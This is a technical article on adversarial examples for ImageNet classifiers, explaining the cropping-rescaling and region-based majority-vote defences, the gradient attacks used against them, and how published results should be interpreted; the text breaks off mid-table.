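# Cropping-rescaling and region-based classification as defences for ImageNet classifiers, and the attacks on them

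## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and what an attacker may know

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "German shepherd" to a picture. Small deliberate changes to the picture, often too small for a person to see, can make the network give a wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013, and researchers have since proposed many defences. Cropping-rescaling and region-based classification, both from 2017, are two of the simpler ones. They change how a trained network is used without changing what it has learned. In cropping-rescaling, the defender cuts random pieces out of the picture, enlarges each to the network's full input size and averages the predictions. In region-based classification, the defender makes many copies of the picture, adds slight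 random noise to each and takes the label that the network gives most often. In both cases, the defender hopes that the randomness will stop the attacker's carefully fitted change from working.

The word "region" invites a mix-up. A crop is a region of the picture in the everyday sense, a rectangle with everything around it cut away. The region in region-based classification is a set of whole images. To see this, think of an image as a long list of pixel values, and so as a single point in a space with one dimension per value. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, take the hypercube $B(x,r)$ around an image $x$. An image $y$, with pixel values between 0 and 1 as usual, belongs to it if

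$$\max_j |x_j - y_j| \le r$$

The hypercube therefore contains all the images in which no pixel value differs from the matching value in $x$ by more than $r$. (Cao and Gong call $r$ the hypercube's length, although each side measures $2r$.) Each of these images shows the whole scene with a little noise added.

### From pixel values to a label

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs and a standard test for classifiers. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017), which tested cropping-rescaling as a defence, used a version with 1.2 million training images and 50,000 test images, each belonging to one of 1,000 classes. The photographs vary in size. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) tested both defences on ImageNet pictures converted to 224 by 224 pixels.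 Each of these pictures consists of 150,528 numbers, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Papers on attacks usually divide them by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1 and the smallest step, one grey level, is about 0.004.

The network turns these numbers into 1,000 scores called logits, one for each class. Write $Z(x)_i$ for the logit of class $i$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

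$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A class whose logit is 2 higher than another's gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the probability. The label is the class with the highest probability, and top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which that label is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the true class is among the five most probable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacks an Inception v3 network with a top-1 accuracy of 78.0% and a top-5 accuracy of 93.9%. The ResNet-50 network of Guo and colleagues reaches about 76% top-1 on untouched photographs. If a defence around that network keeps 50% accuracy under attack, the baseline for comparison is 76% rather than 100%.

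### What the gradient gives an attacker

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $\ell(x,y) = -\log F(x)_y$, where $y$ is the true label. It is near 0 when the network gives the true label a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls toward 0. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, while the pictures stay fixed. An attacker who has the weights can instead hold them fixed and adjust the picture.

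To decide how to change the image, an attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x \ell(x,y)$. It is a list of 150,528 slopes, one per pixel value. Raising a value slightly increases the loss if its slope is positive, and lowering it slightly does so if the slope is negative. Backpropagation, the backward pass through the layers that is also used in training, computes the whole list at once.

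Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute the fact that changes of one or two grey levels can change an image's label to the large number of pixel values. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$, an attacker who moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score increases it by $\epsilon m n$. At one grey level per value ($\epsilon = 1/255$) and $n = 150{,}528$, that is about $590m$. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If the weights are about equally large, it typically changes the score by $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or roughly $1.5m$, which is nearly 400 times less.

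Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the same reasoning to apply. They changed the label GoogLeNet gave an ImageNet photograph by altering each value in the image by about one grey level. The same arithmetic may explain why an ordinary network can tolerate a fair amount of random noise, as region-based classification requires.

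### Three attacks

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, applies this idea in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x,y)\big)$$

The attacker computes one gradient and moves every pixel value with a non-zero slope up or down by $\epsilon$, or by less where needed to keep the value between 0 and 1. This method is quick but rather crude, because it assumes that the slopes stay the same between the original picture and the new one.

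Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh at each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied, step $t$ is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x^t,y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, the operation that puts the image back inside the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. If the budget is a maximum change of $\epsilon$ per value, projecting just means clipping any value that has strayed further than $\epsilon$ from the original. FGSM is the case of a single step of size $\epsilon$. PGD usually begins at a random point inside the budget, and the attacker can restart it from others. Guo and colleagues used an older relative, iterated FGSM, which begins at the original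 picture; they ran ten steps and controlled the total change through the step size.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs), using networks whose gradients an attacker can compute directly. It is much weaker evidence that a defence is robust if the defence randomises the gradient or cuts it off, because PGD can then fail for lack of a usable gradient even though adversarial examples exist.

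With PGD the attacker fixes the budget and looks for the highest loss inside it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked instead for the smallest change that works. For a wanted label $t$, their best-known attack minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 \;+\; c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term is the squared size of the change. The second measures how far the highest logit among the other classes exceeds the target class's logit. Once the target class leads by $\kappa$, the second term can fall no further, so the optimiser can only improve the result by making the change smaller. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and the attacker chooses it by binary search. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner write $x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$ and search over $w$, which may take any value.

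The confidence margin $\kappa$ matters a good deal for defences that slightly alter the image. At $\kappa = 0$ the search ends close to the boundary between two labels, where a slight alteration may move the image back across it. A larger $\kappa$ makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label but requires a larger change to the image. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and measured how often adversarial examples made on one also fooled the other. The share rose steadily as $\kappa$ went from 0 to 20 and then levelled off near 100%. Guo and colleagues kept $\kappa$ at 0 and produced larger changes by multiplying the optimised change by a constant, without optimising it again.

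### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong label the attacker chose. FGSM and PGD as written above are untargeted. For a targeted version, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen label and steps in the direction that decreases it. The Carlini-Wagner formula is targeted, but Guo and colleagues used an untargeted version that pushes the logit of the original label below the highest logit among the other labels.

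With 1,000 classes, forcing a chosen wrong label can be much harder than causing any wrong label. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on Inception v3, the one-step sign attack made the classifier mislabel every image but produced a randomly chosen label only 2% of the time. An iterated sign attack produced the chosen label 99% of the time, and their own attack did so every time.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) notes that papers proposing attacks tend to report targeted ones, while papers proposing defences tend to report untargeted ones, because each choice supports a stronger claim. Athalye and colleagues had a further reason to use targeted attacks on ImageNet, where confusing a German shepherd with a Doberman may not mean much. If a targeted attack succeeds on 60% of images, robust accuracy (the share still labelled correctly under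 the attack) can be below 40%, since some of the remaining images may have received a different wrong label.

### Measuring the change

Papers state perturbation budgets in several units. Let $\delta_j$ be the change to pixel value $j$, and let $n$ be the number of pixel values. The maximum change, or $L_\infty$ distance, is the largest $|\delta_j|$. The Euclidean length, or $L_2$ distance, is $\sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}$. Root-mean-square (RMS) distortion is the $L_2$ distance divided by $\sqrt{n}$. A 224 by 224 colour image has $n = 150{,}528$ pixel values, so $\sqrt{n}$ is about 388.

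If an attacker changes every value by 0.01, about two and a half grey levels, the maximum change and the RMS distortion are both 0.01, and the Euclidean length is 3.88. If the attacker instead changes only one value in a hundred, but by 0.1, the RMS distortion and the Euclidean length stay the same, while the maximum change is ten times larger. Carlini and Wagner describe the $L_2$ distance as "Euclidean (root-mean-square)", although the Euclidean length and the RMS distortion differ by a factor of 388 for an image of this size.

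Guo and colleagues use normalised $L_2$ dissimilarity, the Euclidean length of the change divided by that of the original image, averaged over the test images. For a single image, this equals the RMS distortion divided by the RMS pixel value. An image with an RMS pixel value of 0.5 and an RMS distortion of 0.01 has a dissimilarity of 0.02. At a dissimilarity of 0.06, which they often report, the same image would have an RMS distortion of 0.03, nearly eight grey levels.

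Pixel values are at most 1, so the dissimilarity is never smaller than the RMS distortion. Athalye and colleagues therefore made an error in their text when they gave the budget for their attack on Guo and colleagues' defences as an RMS distortion of 0.05 and a dissimilarity of 0.01. Their summary table gives the RMS distortion as 0.005, which is consistent with that dissimilarity.

None of these measures matches human perception closely, but they make claims testable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a classifier that fails against such small bounded changes will almost certainly also fail under more realistic conditions.

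### What the attacker knows

A black-box attacker does not have the network's weights, and commonly makes adversarial examples on another network, hoping that they transfer. A gray-box attacker has the weights but does not know about the defence, and so attacks the network alone. A white-box attacker has the weights and knows the defence, including the distribution from which it draws its random numbers, but not the numbers it will draw.

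The original papers do not always use the box terms this way. Athalye and colleagues remark that authors apply them to slightly different situations, "often overloading the same word". Guo and colleagues mostly use "gray-box" as defined above, but at one point describe gray-box results as robustness "in the white-box setting". The mismatch is more serious in Cao and Gong, who call their setting white-box because the attacker knows the network, the size of the hypercube and the number of samples. But a majority vote has no gradient, so they computed their attacks on the point classifier, the ordinary network that labels a single image, and then used the resulting images against the vote. A gray-box attacker would have produced most of the same attacks. The exception is a variant that deliberately enlarges the finished change to get past the vote.

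Carlini and colleagues call resistance to attackers who do not know of the defence "an absolute bare-minimum" and say it in no way suggests that the defence will withstand anything further. They start from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows how it works. A defender may still keep a small secret, provided it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each picture meet these conditions, but a single fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction. Cropping-rescaling and region-based classification can both draw fresh numbers each time, so it is fair to assume that the attacker does not know those numbers, but not that the attacker does not know the procedure.

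An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence after that defence has been fully specified. Adaptive attacks on randomised defences often use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over many random draws. If a defence includes a step with no useful gradient, attackers often use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces that step with a differentiable approximation when computing gradients. An evaluation that uses these techniques can still miss a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen published defences they examined by using attacks better fitted to each one, although nearly all of the original papers had already included tests with adaptive attacks.

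## Cropping and rescaling: the procedure and its results against unaware attackers

Researchers routinely used crops to raise a classifier's accuracy before anyone proposed cropping as a defence. The designers of GoogLeNet, for instance, averaged its predictions over many crops of each picture. Two early papers then reported that cropping an adversarial example often restores the correct label.

### Two early studies of crops

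Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, used the ImageNet networks AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG. For each photograph they looked for the smallest change that pushed the true class out of the network's five most probable classes. They then cut out part of the changed picture, resized it to the network's input size and classified the result. They call this step a foveation, after the fovea, the small area of the retina where vision is sharpest.

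On pictures with changes found by an optimiser, top-5 accuracy was about 1% or less. When Luo and colleagues cropped each picture to the hand-drawn box around its object, accuracy rose to 78% for AlexNet and 83% for the other two networks, compared with 78%, 87% and 85% on whole, unaltered pictures. A defender has no hand-drawn boxes, but three crops chosen by a program that predicts where people look did nearly as well, at 71% to 82%. Against changes based on the sign of the gradient, the three crops gave 67% to 73%.

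To explain this, Luo and colleagues use a version of the weighted-sum argument. Close to a given photograph $x$, they suppose, the score of a class is roughly a weighted sum $w \cdot x$. Cropping and resizing is also a linear operation; call it $T$. If the attacker adds a change $\delta$, the score after the crop is

$$w \cdot T(x+\delta) = w \cdot T(x) + w \cdot T(\delta)$$

The first term should change little under cropping and rescaling, because the network has learned from objects in many positions and sizes. They hypothesise that this tolerance does not extend to the perturbation, so the second term would shrink.

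For example, suppose six neighbouring weights, all of size 1, have the signs + − + + − −, and the attacker changes each pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the matching direction. The score rises by $6\epsilon$. If the change slides one place to the right, with the last value moving to the front, its signs become − + − + + −. Only two of the six now match their weights, and the score falls by $2\epsilon$. The object also moves by one pixel, but a dog moved by one pixel still looks like a dog. Real networks do not lose the match so completely, partly because a convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position. Luo and colleagues checked their hypothesis by measuring how much a crop changed the true class's score on the clean picture and how much it changed the perturbation's effect on that score, and found that the perturbation's effect changed more.

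These high accuracies may overstate the defence, because the smallest change that fools a network leaves the picture only just on the wrong side of a boundary, where almost any disturbance may bring it back. Luo and colleagues also tested changes of one fixed size for every picture, about five grey levels per pixel on average. Ten standard crops, each keeping 79% of the picture's area, then raised top-5 accuracy from 12% to 48% for AlexNet, from 16% to 56% for GoogLeNet and from 15% to 40% for VGG. These gains are large, but the same ten crops gave 81% to 90% on untouched photographs. With only three of the ten crops, accuracy under attack was six to eight points lower, so averaging over more crops helped somewhat.

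Luo and colleagues also computed perturbations for the cropped object itself. These reduced accuracy on that crop to 3% or less, but shifting the crop slightly to include some background brought accuracy back to between 77% and 83%. They concluded that a defender can always choose a different crop from the one the attacker used. Random cropping already does this, and their conclusion assumes that the attacker prepares for one crop at a time.

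Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, started from the observation that scanners and cameras always shift, blur or trim a picture slightly. Most of their tests used MNIST digits and a network with 98.96% accuracy. They took 10,000 FGSM examples, made by raising $\epsilon$ for each digit until the label changed, so the network initially misclassified all of them. Cropping each 28 by 28 image to 27 by 27 and enlarging it again raised accuracy from zero to 78.28%. On a second set, made with the gradient itself instead of its sign, accuracy rose to 76.16%. Summing the predictions over five crops, one from the centre and one from each corner, raised accuracy on the two sets to 90.94% and 81.66% respectively. On unmodified digits, accuracy fell only slightly, to 98.35% with one crop and 98.67% with five.

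Trimming one row and one column of pixels undid three quarters of the attacks, but these examples too had barely crossed the decision boundary. Graese and colleagues ran only a small test on ImageNet, with GoogLeNet and 15,000 FGSM examples. Top-1 accuracy was 63% after they shifted, blurred and cropped the images and added noise, so the figure does not isolate the effect of cropping. They called adversarial examples for machine-read text "an academic curiosity, not a security threat", but conceded that their argument does not cover an attacker who sends an image file straight to the classifier. The later ImageNet work assumes this kind of attacker.

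### The procedure with 30 crops

Guo and colleagues, who credit the idea to Graese and colleagues in the published version of their paper, crop far more severely. The defender takes the 224 by 224 image and does the following:

1. Choose 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels.
2. Enlarge each square to 224 by 224, the size the network expects.
3. Run the unchanged network on each enlarged square.
4. Average the 30 predictions and take the class with the highest average.

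If $C_k$ cuts out the $k$-th square and $R$ enlarges it, the defended prediction is

$$\bar{F}(x) = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{k=1}^{30} F\big(R(C_k(x))\big)$$

The paper does not specify whether the averaged predictions are probabilities or logits. In Guo and colleagues' released code they appear to be logits. The choice can matter when a decision is close, because a single crop can add at most 1/30 to an average of probabilities but can shift an average of logits much further if its logits are extreme.

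Each square covers 16% of the picture and can take 135 positions along each side, which gives 18,225 possible squares. If the defender draws them uniformly, a pixel at the centre of the picture lies in a given square with probability $(90/135)^2 = 4/9$, and so appears in about 13 of the 30. A pixel in the corner lies in only one of the 18,225. An attacker who does not know about the crops and spreads the change over the whole picture therefore wastes some of it near the edges.

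Enlarging the crop further disrupts the perturbation, because the attacker fitted it to the network's response at the original scale. Each side grows by a factor of about 2.5, so a pattern that changed sign from one pixel to the next now changes sign every two or three pixels, and interpolation blurs the transitions. The object grows by the same factor, but the network has learned to recognise objects at different scales.

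Thirty overlapping crops of one altered picture all share the alteration, so the network's errors on them are not independent. If the perturbation still works after cropping and enlargement, it may well work in most of the crops at once, and averaging will not remove it. Graese and colleagues assumed independence in a similar case, the frames from a car's camera. If a network labels each frame correctly 90% of the time, they put the chance of it getting 15 out of 30 frames wrong at about one in a million, though their own formula gives about one in six million. But thirty frames of one altered road sign also share the alteration.

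### What the crops cost on untouched photographs

Guo and colleagues report that cropping-rescaling reaches 65.41% top-1 accuracy on unattacked images, about 11 points below the 76% that their ResNet-50 reaches on whole images. Some of the cropped squares will contain only grass or sky, others only part of an animal, and enlarging a square adds no detail.

The ten large crops that Luo and colleagues tested raised AlexNet's top-5 accuracy on untouched photographs from 78% to 81%. But a crop that keeps most of the picture moves and enlarges the perturbation much less than a small crop does. The defender probably has to trade accuracy on untouched photographs against disruption of the perturbation, although Guo and colleagues fixed the crop size at 90 pixels and did not report how accuracy varies with it.

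### The experiments on ImageNet

Guo and colleagues computed their adversarial images on a ResNet-50 without any defence and then classified them with the defence in place. They used four untargeted attacks: FGSM, iterated FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool. DeepFool treats the boundary between two labels as flat near the current image and steps towards it. For a classifier with two classes, whose label is the sign of a score $h$, one step is

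$$x^{(m)} = x^{(m-1)} - \epsilon\,\frac{h(x^{(m-1)})}{\|\nabla h(x^{(m-1)})\|_2^2}\,\nabla h(x^{(m-1)})$$

With $\epsilon = 1$, this step lands exactly on the boundary if the boundary is flat. It usually is not, so the attacker repeats the step. When there are more than two classes, the attacker moves towards the nearest boundary. Guo and colleagues allowed five steps and increased $\epsilon$ to get larger changes.

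Guo and colleagues plotted top-1 accuracy for every attack against normalised $L_2$ dissimilarity, from 0 up to about 0.08. Without a defence, FGSM changed the network's prediction for 80% to 90% of images, and the other attacks changed it for nearly all of them. When the network's predictions were averaged over 30 crops, it labelled 40% to 60% of the adversarial images correctly. Guo and colleagues give 76%, the accuracy on whole images, as the best achievable result, but the realistic ceiling for this defence is closer to 65%, because the crops reach only 65.41% on unmodified images.

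The same paper tests four other transformations. Bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value to one of eight levels, and JPEG compression (at quality 75 out of 100) discards fine detail. Total variance minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and computes the smoothest image that roughly agrees with them. Quilting rebuilds the picture from 5 by 5 patches taken from a library of a million clean ones. With a network that had not been trained on such images, the last two gave 30% to 40% accuracy under attack, less than the crops. Guo and colleagues then retrained a network on each kind of transformed image, which helped a great deal as long as the attacker still used the original network. In that case, quilting alone gave 64% to 66% accuracy at a dissimilarity of 0.06. When the attacker had the retrained weights but still didn't know about the quilting, accuracy fell to between 31% and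 40%. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG were weak in that setting. Guo and colleagues nevertheless considered total variance minimisation and quilting their strongest defences, mainly because both are random and hard to differentiate, whereas cropping and enlarging are easy to differentiate.

They also combined methods by averaging predictions over ten crops of images they already smoothed or quilted. Against attacks computed on the original ResNet-50, adding the crops raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by only about one percentage point, for example from 65.80% to 67.11% against DeepFool.

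The most direct comparison is the gray-box one, with each attack computed on the network actually in use. The figures are top-1 accuracy in per cent, at an average dissimilarity of 0.06:

| Defence | No attack | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping-rescaling | 65.41 | 49.52 | 43.89 | 44.92 | 41.06 |
| Total variance minimisation | 66.29 | 31.37 | 40.99 | 44.69 | 48.41 |
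| Quilting | 69.66 | 39.55 | 33.22 | 34.54 | 30.51 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.3 | 69.15 | 5.07 | 1.84 | 22.23 |

With cropping-rescaling, accuracy is 16 to 24 percentage points lower under attack than on untouched photographs. FGSM lowers it least, but FGSM also failed most often against the undefended network, so some of the 49.52% of pictures classified correctly under that attack would have been classified correctly without cropping. Of the three transformations, cropping does best against every attack except Carlini-Wagner, though against DeepFool it beats total variance minimisation by only a quarter of a point.

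### The adversarially trained baseline

The last row shows a released model, tested by Guo and colleagues, that was defended with ensemble adversarial training. In adversarial training, the defender includes adversarial examples in the training data. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes the ensemble version, in which some of those examples come from other, already trained networks, so that the network does not merely adapt to attacks on itself. The model that Guo and colleagues tested had trained on one-step FGSM examples. (Their text calls it an Inception-ResNet-v2, but their table caption calls it an Inception-v4.) It resists FGSM better than any of the transformations do, but fails almost completely against the iterated attack and DeepFool.

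Guo and colleagues calculate that their defences are 18 to 24 times more robust against DeepFool than this baseline, an adversarially trained network. The arithmetic is correct, but the two attackers had different access to the defences. An adversarially trained network's whole defence is in its weights, so an attacker who has the weights has the full defence. The attacker facing cropping-rescaling has only the network and never sees the crops. Guo and colleagues mention this as one of two "small differences" in assumptions, the other being that the baseline was trained with advance knowledge of one of the attacks, which gave it an advantage. The first difference does not look small, because comparing a gray-box test of one method with what is in effect a white-box test of another cannot show which would hold up better against an attacker who knows about both.

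### How far the results can be trusted

Guo and colleagues point out that their ResNet-50 had trained on randomly cropped and rescaled pictures, as is standard, but not on pictures altered in any of the other four ways. It was therefore better at handling crops whether or not an image was adversarial, which may explain part of cropping's lead in the first experiment. The gray-box table is a fairer comparison because it also uses networks trained on the other transformations, and there the lead over total variance minimisation mostly disappears. This caveat applies more to the ranking of the transformations than to the 41% to 50% that the crops kept under attack, because a defender who uses an off-the-shelf ImageNet network will usually get one trained on crops too.

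The strength of the attacks is a bigger worry. The presets in Guo and colleagues' released code scale up the finished Carlini-Wagner changes by a factor of 31.5 to reach a dissimilarity of about 0.06 on the ordinary ResNet-50. The optimiser's original changes therefore had a dissimilarity of only about 0.002, which for a typical photograph is a fraction of a grey level per pixel value. An attacker who used the full 0.06 from the start could look for a change that makes the network far more confident in a wrong label, and such a change might survive cropping more often. For the network trained on images smoothed by total variance minimisation, the factor was 126, which may partly explain why this transformation scores best against Carlini-Wagner but not against the other attacks.

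Even so, the basic finding seems sound for attackers unaware of the defence. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the results on an Inception v3 network at a dissimilarity of 0.01, where the best of the five transformations keep more than 60% top-1 accuracy. Given this and the earlier tests by Luo and colleagues on three other networks, the effect is unlikely to be peculiar to ResNet-50.

None of these accuracies was measured against an attacker who planned for random crops. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that Guo and colleagues did not test their defences against attackers who adapt to them, and Guo and colleagues left such attacks to future work. Their code does include a partly adapted Carlini-Wagner attack, with an optional setting that takes the gradient at one step in three from a random, enlarged crop and pastes it back into the matching part of the picture. The paper reports no results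 for this kind of attack. Athalye and colleagues later broke cropping-rescaling by applying EOT directly, averaging the gradient over many random crops.

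## Region-based classification: a majority vote over noisy copies of the image

Cao and Gong began with a measurement which suggested that adding random noise to an image helps against attacks. It isn't obvious why it should, because noise leaves the attacker's change in place and adds random changes of its own, whereas cropping and enlarging displaces the attacker's change.

### Noise around an adversarial digit

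Cao and Gong picked one MNIST image of a 0 at random. For each of the nine wrong digits, they made adversarial examples with three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimise the $L_2$ distance, the $L_\infty$ distance and the number of pixels changed ($L_0$). Around each of the 27 results, they drew 10,000 random points from a hypercube with $r = 0.3$, which lets every pixel value move by up to 77 grey levels, and recorded the network's label for each point. The network labelled almost all the points around the unaltered image as 0. It also labelled a majority of the points around most of the adversarial examples as 0, although it mislabelled the adversarial examples themselves.

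One picture of a 0 is weak evidence, but earlier work had studied noise around adversarial images. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) used two MNIST classifiers and OverFeat, an ImageNet network. For each classifier they made 125 adversarial images, using an optimiser that looked for the smallest change that worked. They added Gaussian noise to each adversarial image and to its original, 100 times at every noise level, with a variance between 1/32 and 32 times that of the attacker's change. The adversarial images were not isolated points, since moving all of them away from the wrong label took noise considerably stronger than the change itself, especially on ImageNet. The original images kept their labels under much stronger noise.

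A vote over noisy copies therefore needs noise that is stronger than the attacker's change but weak enough that the classifier still labels unaltered images correctly. Cao and Gong's noise was strong enough on MNIST. A shift drawn uniformly between $-r$ and $r$ has an RMS size of $r/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.17 for $r = 0.3$. Over the 784 pixels of a digit, this gives a Euclidean length of about 4.8, while the changes made by the targeted Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack in their tests averaged 2.0.

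### Why the copies return to the true label

Suppose that the boundary between two labels is flat and an adversarial image lies just past it. Random noise is as likely to push the image further past the boundary as to push it back, so slightly fewer than half of the noisy copies return to the true label, and the vote repeats the network's mistake. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove this for Gaussian noise: if a two-class classifier decides by the sign of a weighted sum, the vote always gives the same label as the classifier alone. Any benefit must then come mainly from curved boundaries. (On MNIST, the limits at 0 and 1 may also play a part, since noise can only brighten a black pixel.)

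A rough calculation shows how curvature helps. Let the adversarial image lie a distance $d$ past the boundary, and let $\bar\kappa$ be the boundary's average curvature, counted as positive if the boundary bends around the region of the wrong label. The noise moves each copy by some amount $s$ straight towards the true label's region (or away from it, if $s$ is negative), and much further sideways. The squared sideways distance is about $(n-1)r^2/3$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. Over that distance the boundary curves back by about half the squared distance times $\bar\kappa$, so a copy returns to the true label if

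$$s > d - \frac{(n-1)\,r^2\,\bar\kappa}{6}$$

Since $s$ is positive as often as negative, most copies return when $d$ is smaller than the fraction on the right. Even a slight average curvature may be enough, because its effect adds up over all $n-1$ sideways directions. An attack that looks for the smallest change also helps the defender, because it leaves $d$ close to zero.

Measurements on real networks fit this picture. He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, moved outwards from individual images in about a thousand random directions until the label changed. From a typical adversarial example made with the smallest change, a short step in nearly every direction led back to the original class. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, computed the curvature of the decision boundary directly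 for two CIFAR-10 networks. Near natural images, the boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few. Its average curvature had one sign seen from a natural image and the opposite sign seen from a slightly perturbed one. Fawzi and colleagues used this difference to detect perturbed images and recover their labels.

The same work helps explain why untouched pictures tolerate the noise. Fawzi and colleagues took the 200 directions, out of 3,072, in which the boundary curves most and found that the network was far more sensitive to noise in those directions than in the rest. The component of an adversarial change in those 200 directions had 60% to 64% of the change's full length, compared with 25% for random noise, which is about what chance predicts.

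### The voting rule

A network with $L$ classes divides the space of images into $L$ regions, one for each label. Let $A_i(x,r)$ be the volume of the part of the hypercube $B(x,r)$ that the network labels $i$. Region-based classification gives $x$ the label with the largest share:

$$RC(x) = \arg\max_i A_i(x,r)$$

He and colleagues call $r$, which is half the side of the hypercube, its radius.

Nobody can compute these volumes exactly for a neural network, because the regions are too irregular. The defender estimates them instead:

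1. Draw $m$ points uniformly at random from the hypercube.
2. Run the unchanged network on each of the $m$ noisy copies.
3. Count the labels and return the most frequent one.

The winning label needs more votes than any other, which can be less than half the total when there are many classes. Each copy has one vote regardless of how confident the network is, so a few extreme logits cannot dominate the result as they might in an average. The method needs no retraining and works with any classifier that returns a label. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes it as an early form of randomized smoothing, proposed without the proofs that later versions had.

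### How often sampling error flips a vote

Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a dog so that the network labels it "cat". In the hypercube around the altered picture, the network gives "dog" to 60% of the volume and "cat" to the other 40%. The exact rule returns "dog". A defender who draws five copies might get dog, cat, dog, dog, cat, and so also return "dog", by three votes to two. The chance that "dog" wins at least three of the five votes is

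$$0.6^5 + 5(0.6^4)(0.4) + 10(0.6^3)(0.4^2) \approx 0.68$$

With five copies, sampling error flips the result about one time in three. With 100 copies the chance falls to about 2%, and with 1,000, the number Cao and Gong used in their tests, it is about one in ten billion.

Close votes need many more samples. If "dog" has only 51% of the volume, a vote over 1,000 copies is wrong about 26% of the time, and a vote over 10,000 copies is wrong about 2% of the time. But close votes may be fairly rare on ImageNet. When Tabacof and Valle added noise with the same variance as the attacker's change, almost every image either kept its label in all 100 trials or lost it in all of them.

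### Choosing the size of the hypercube

If $r$ is too small, the hypercube around an adversarial example never reaches the true label's region. If $r$ is too large, the hypercube around an unmodified image extends into the regions of wrong labels. Cao and Gong chose $r$ using only unmodified images, because a defender cannot count on having the attacker's examples. They set aside 5,000 training images for validation and measured the point classifier's accuracy on them. Starting from $r = 0$, they raised $r$ in steps of 0.01 as long as the vote was at least as accurate as the point classifier, and kept the last value that met this condition.

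This gave $r = 0.3$ for MNIST and $r = 0.02$, or about five grey levels, for CIFAR-10. The difference is not surprising, since a white digit on a black background stays legible under noise that would ruin a small colour photograph. The search was rather coarse for CIFAR-10, because 0.02 is only two steps from zero and the next value, 0.03, is 50% larger. The search also stops at the first value that fails, even if one or two validation images or the random draws caused the failure. With 1,000 copies per image, testing each value of $r$ takes five million runs of the network.

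The rule prioritises accuracy on unmodified images over robustness. A defender could give up a percentage point or two of that accuracy by choosing a larger $r$, and the calculation above suggests that the defence would then correctly classify adversarial examples somewhat further past the boundary.

### Results against attacks on the point classifier

The point classifier and the vote were equally accurate on the full test sets, labelling 99.4% of MNIST digits and 90.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. For the attacks, Cao and Gong sampled 100 test images per dataset that the point classifier labelled correctly, and attacked each one nine times, once for every wrong label. They computed all the attacks on the point classifier and then ran the vote on the altered images.

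The table gives the attacks' success rates against the vote in per cent, from the longer version of their paper. "Chosen" means that the vote returned the label the attacker wanted, and "any" refers to the untargeted attacks. JSMA, the Jacobian saliency map attack, is an older method that alters the most influential pixels. Against the point classifier, all these attacks succeeded at least 99.9% of the time, except targeted FGSM, which succeeded 38% of the time on MNIST and 72% on CIFAR-10.

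| Attack | MNIST, chosen | MNIST, any | CIFAR-10, chosen | CIFAR-10, any |
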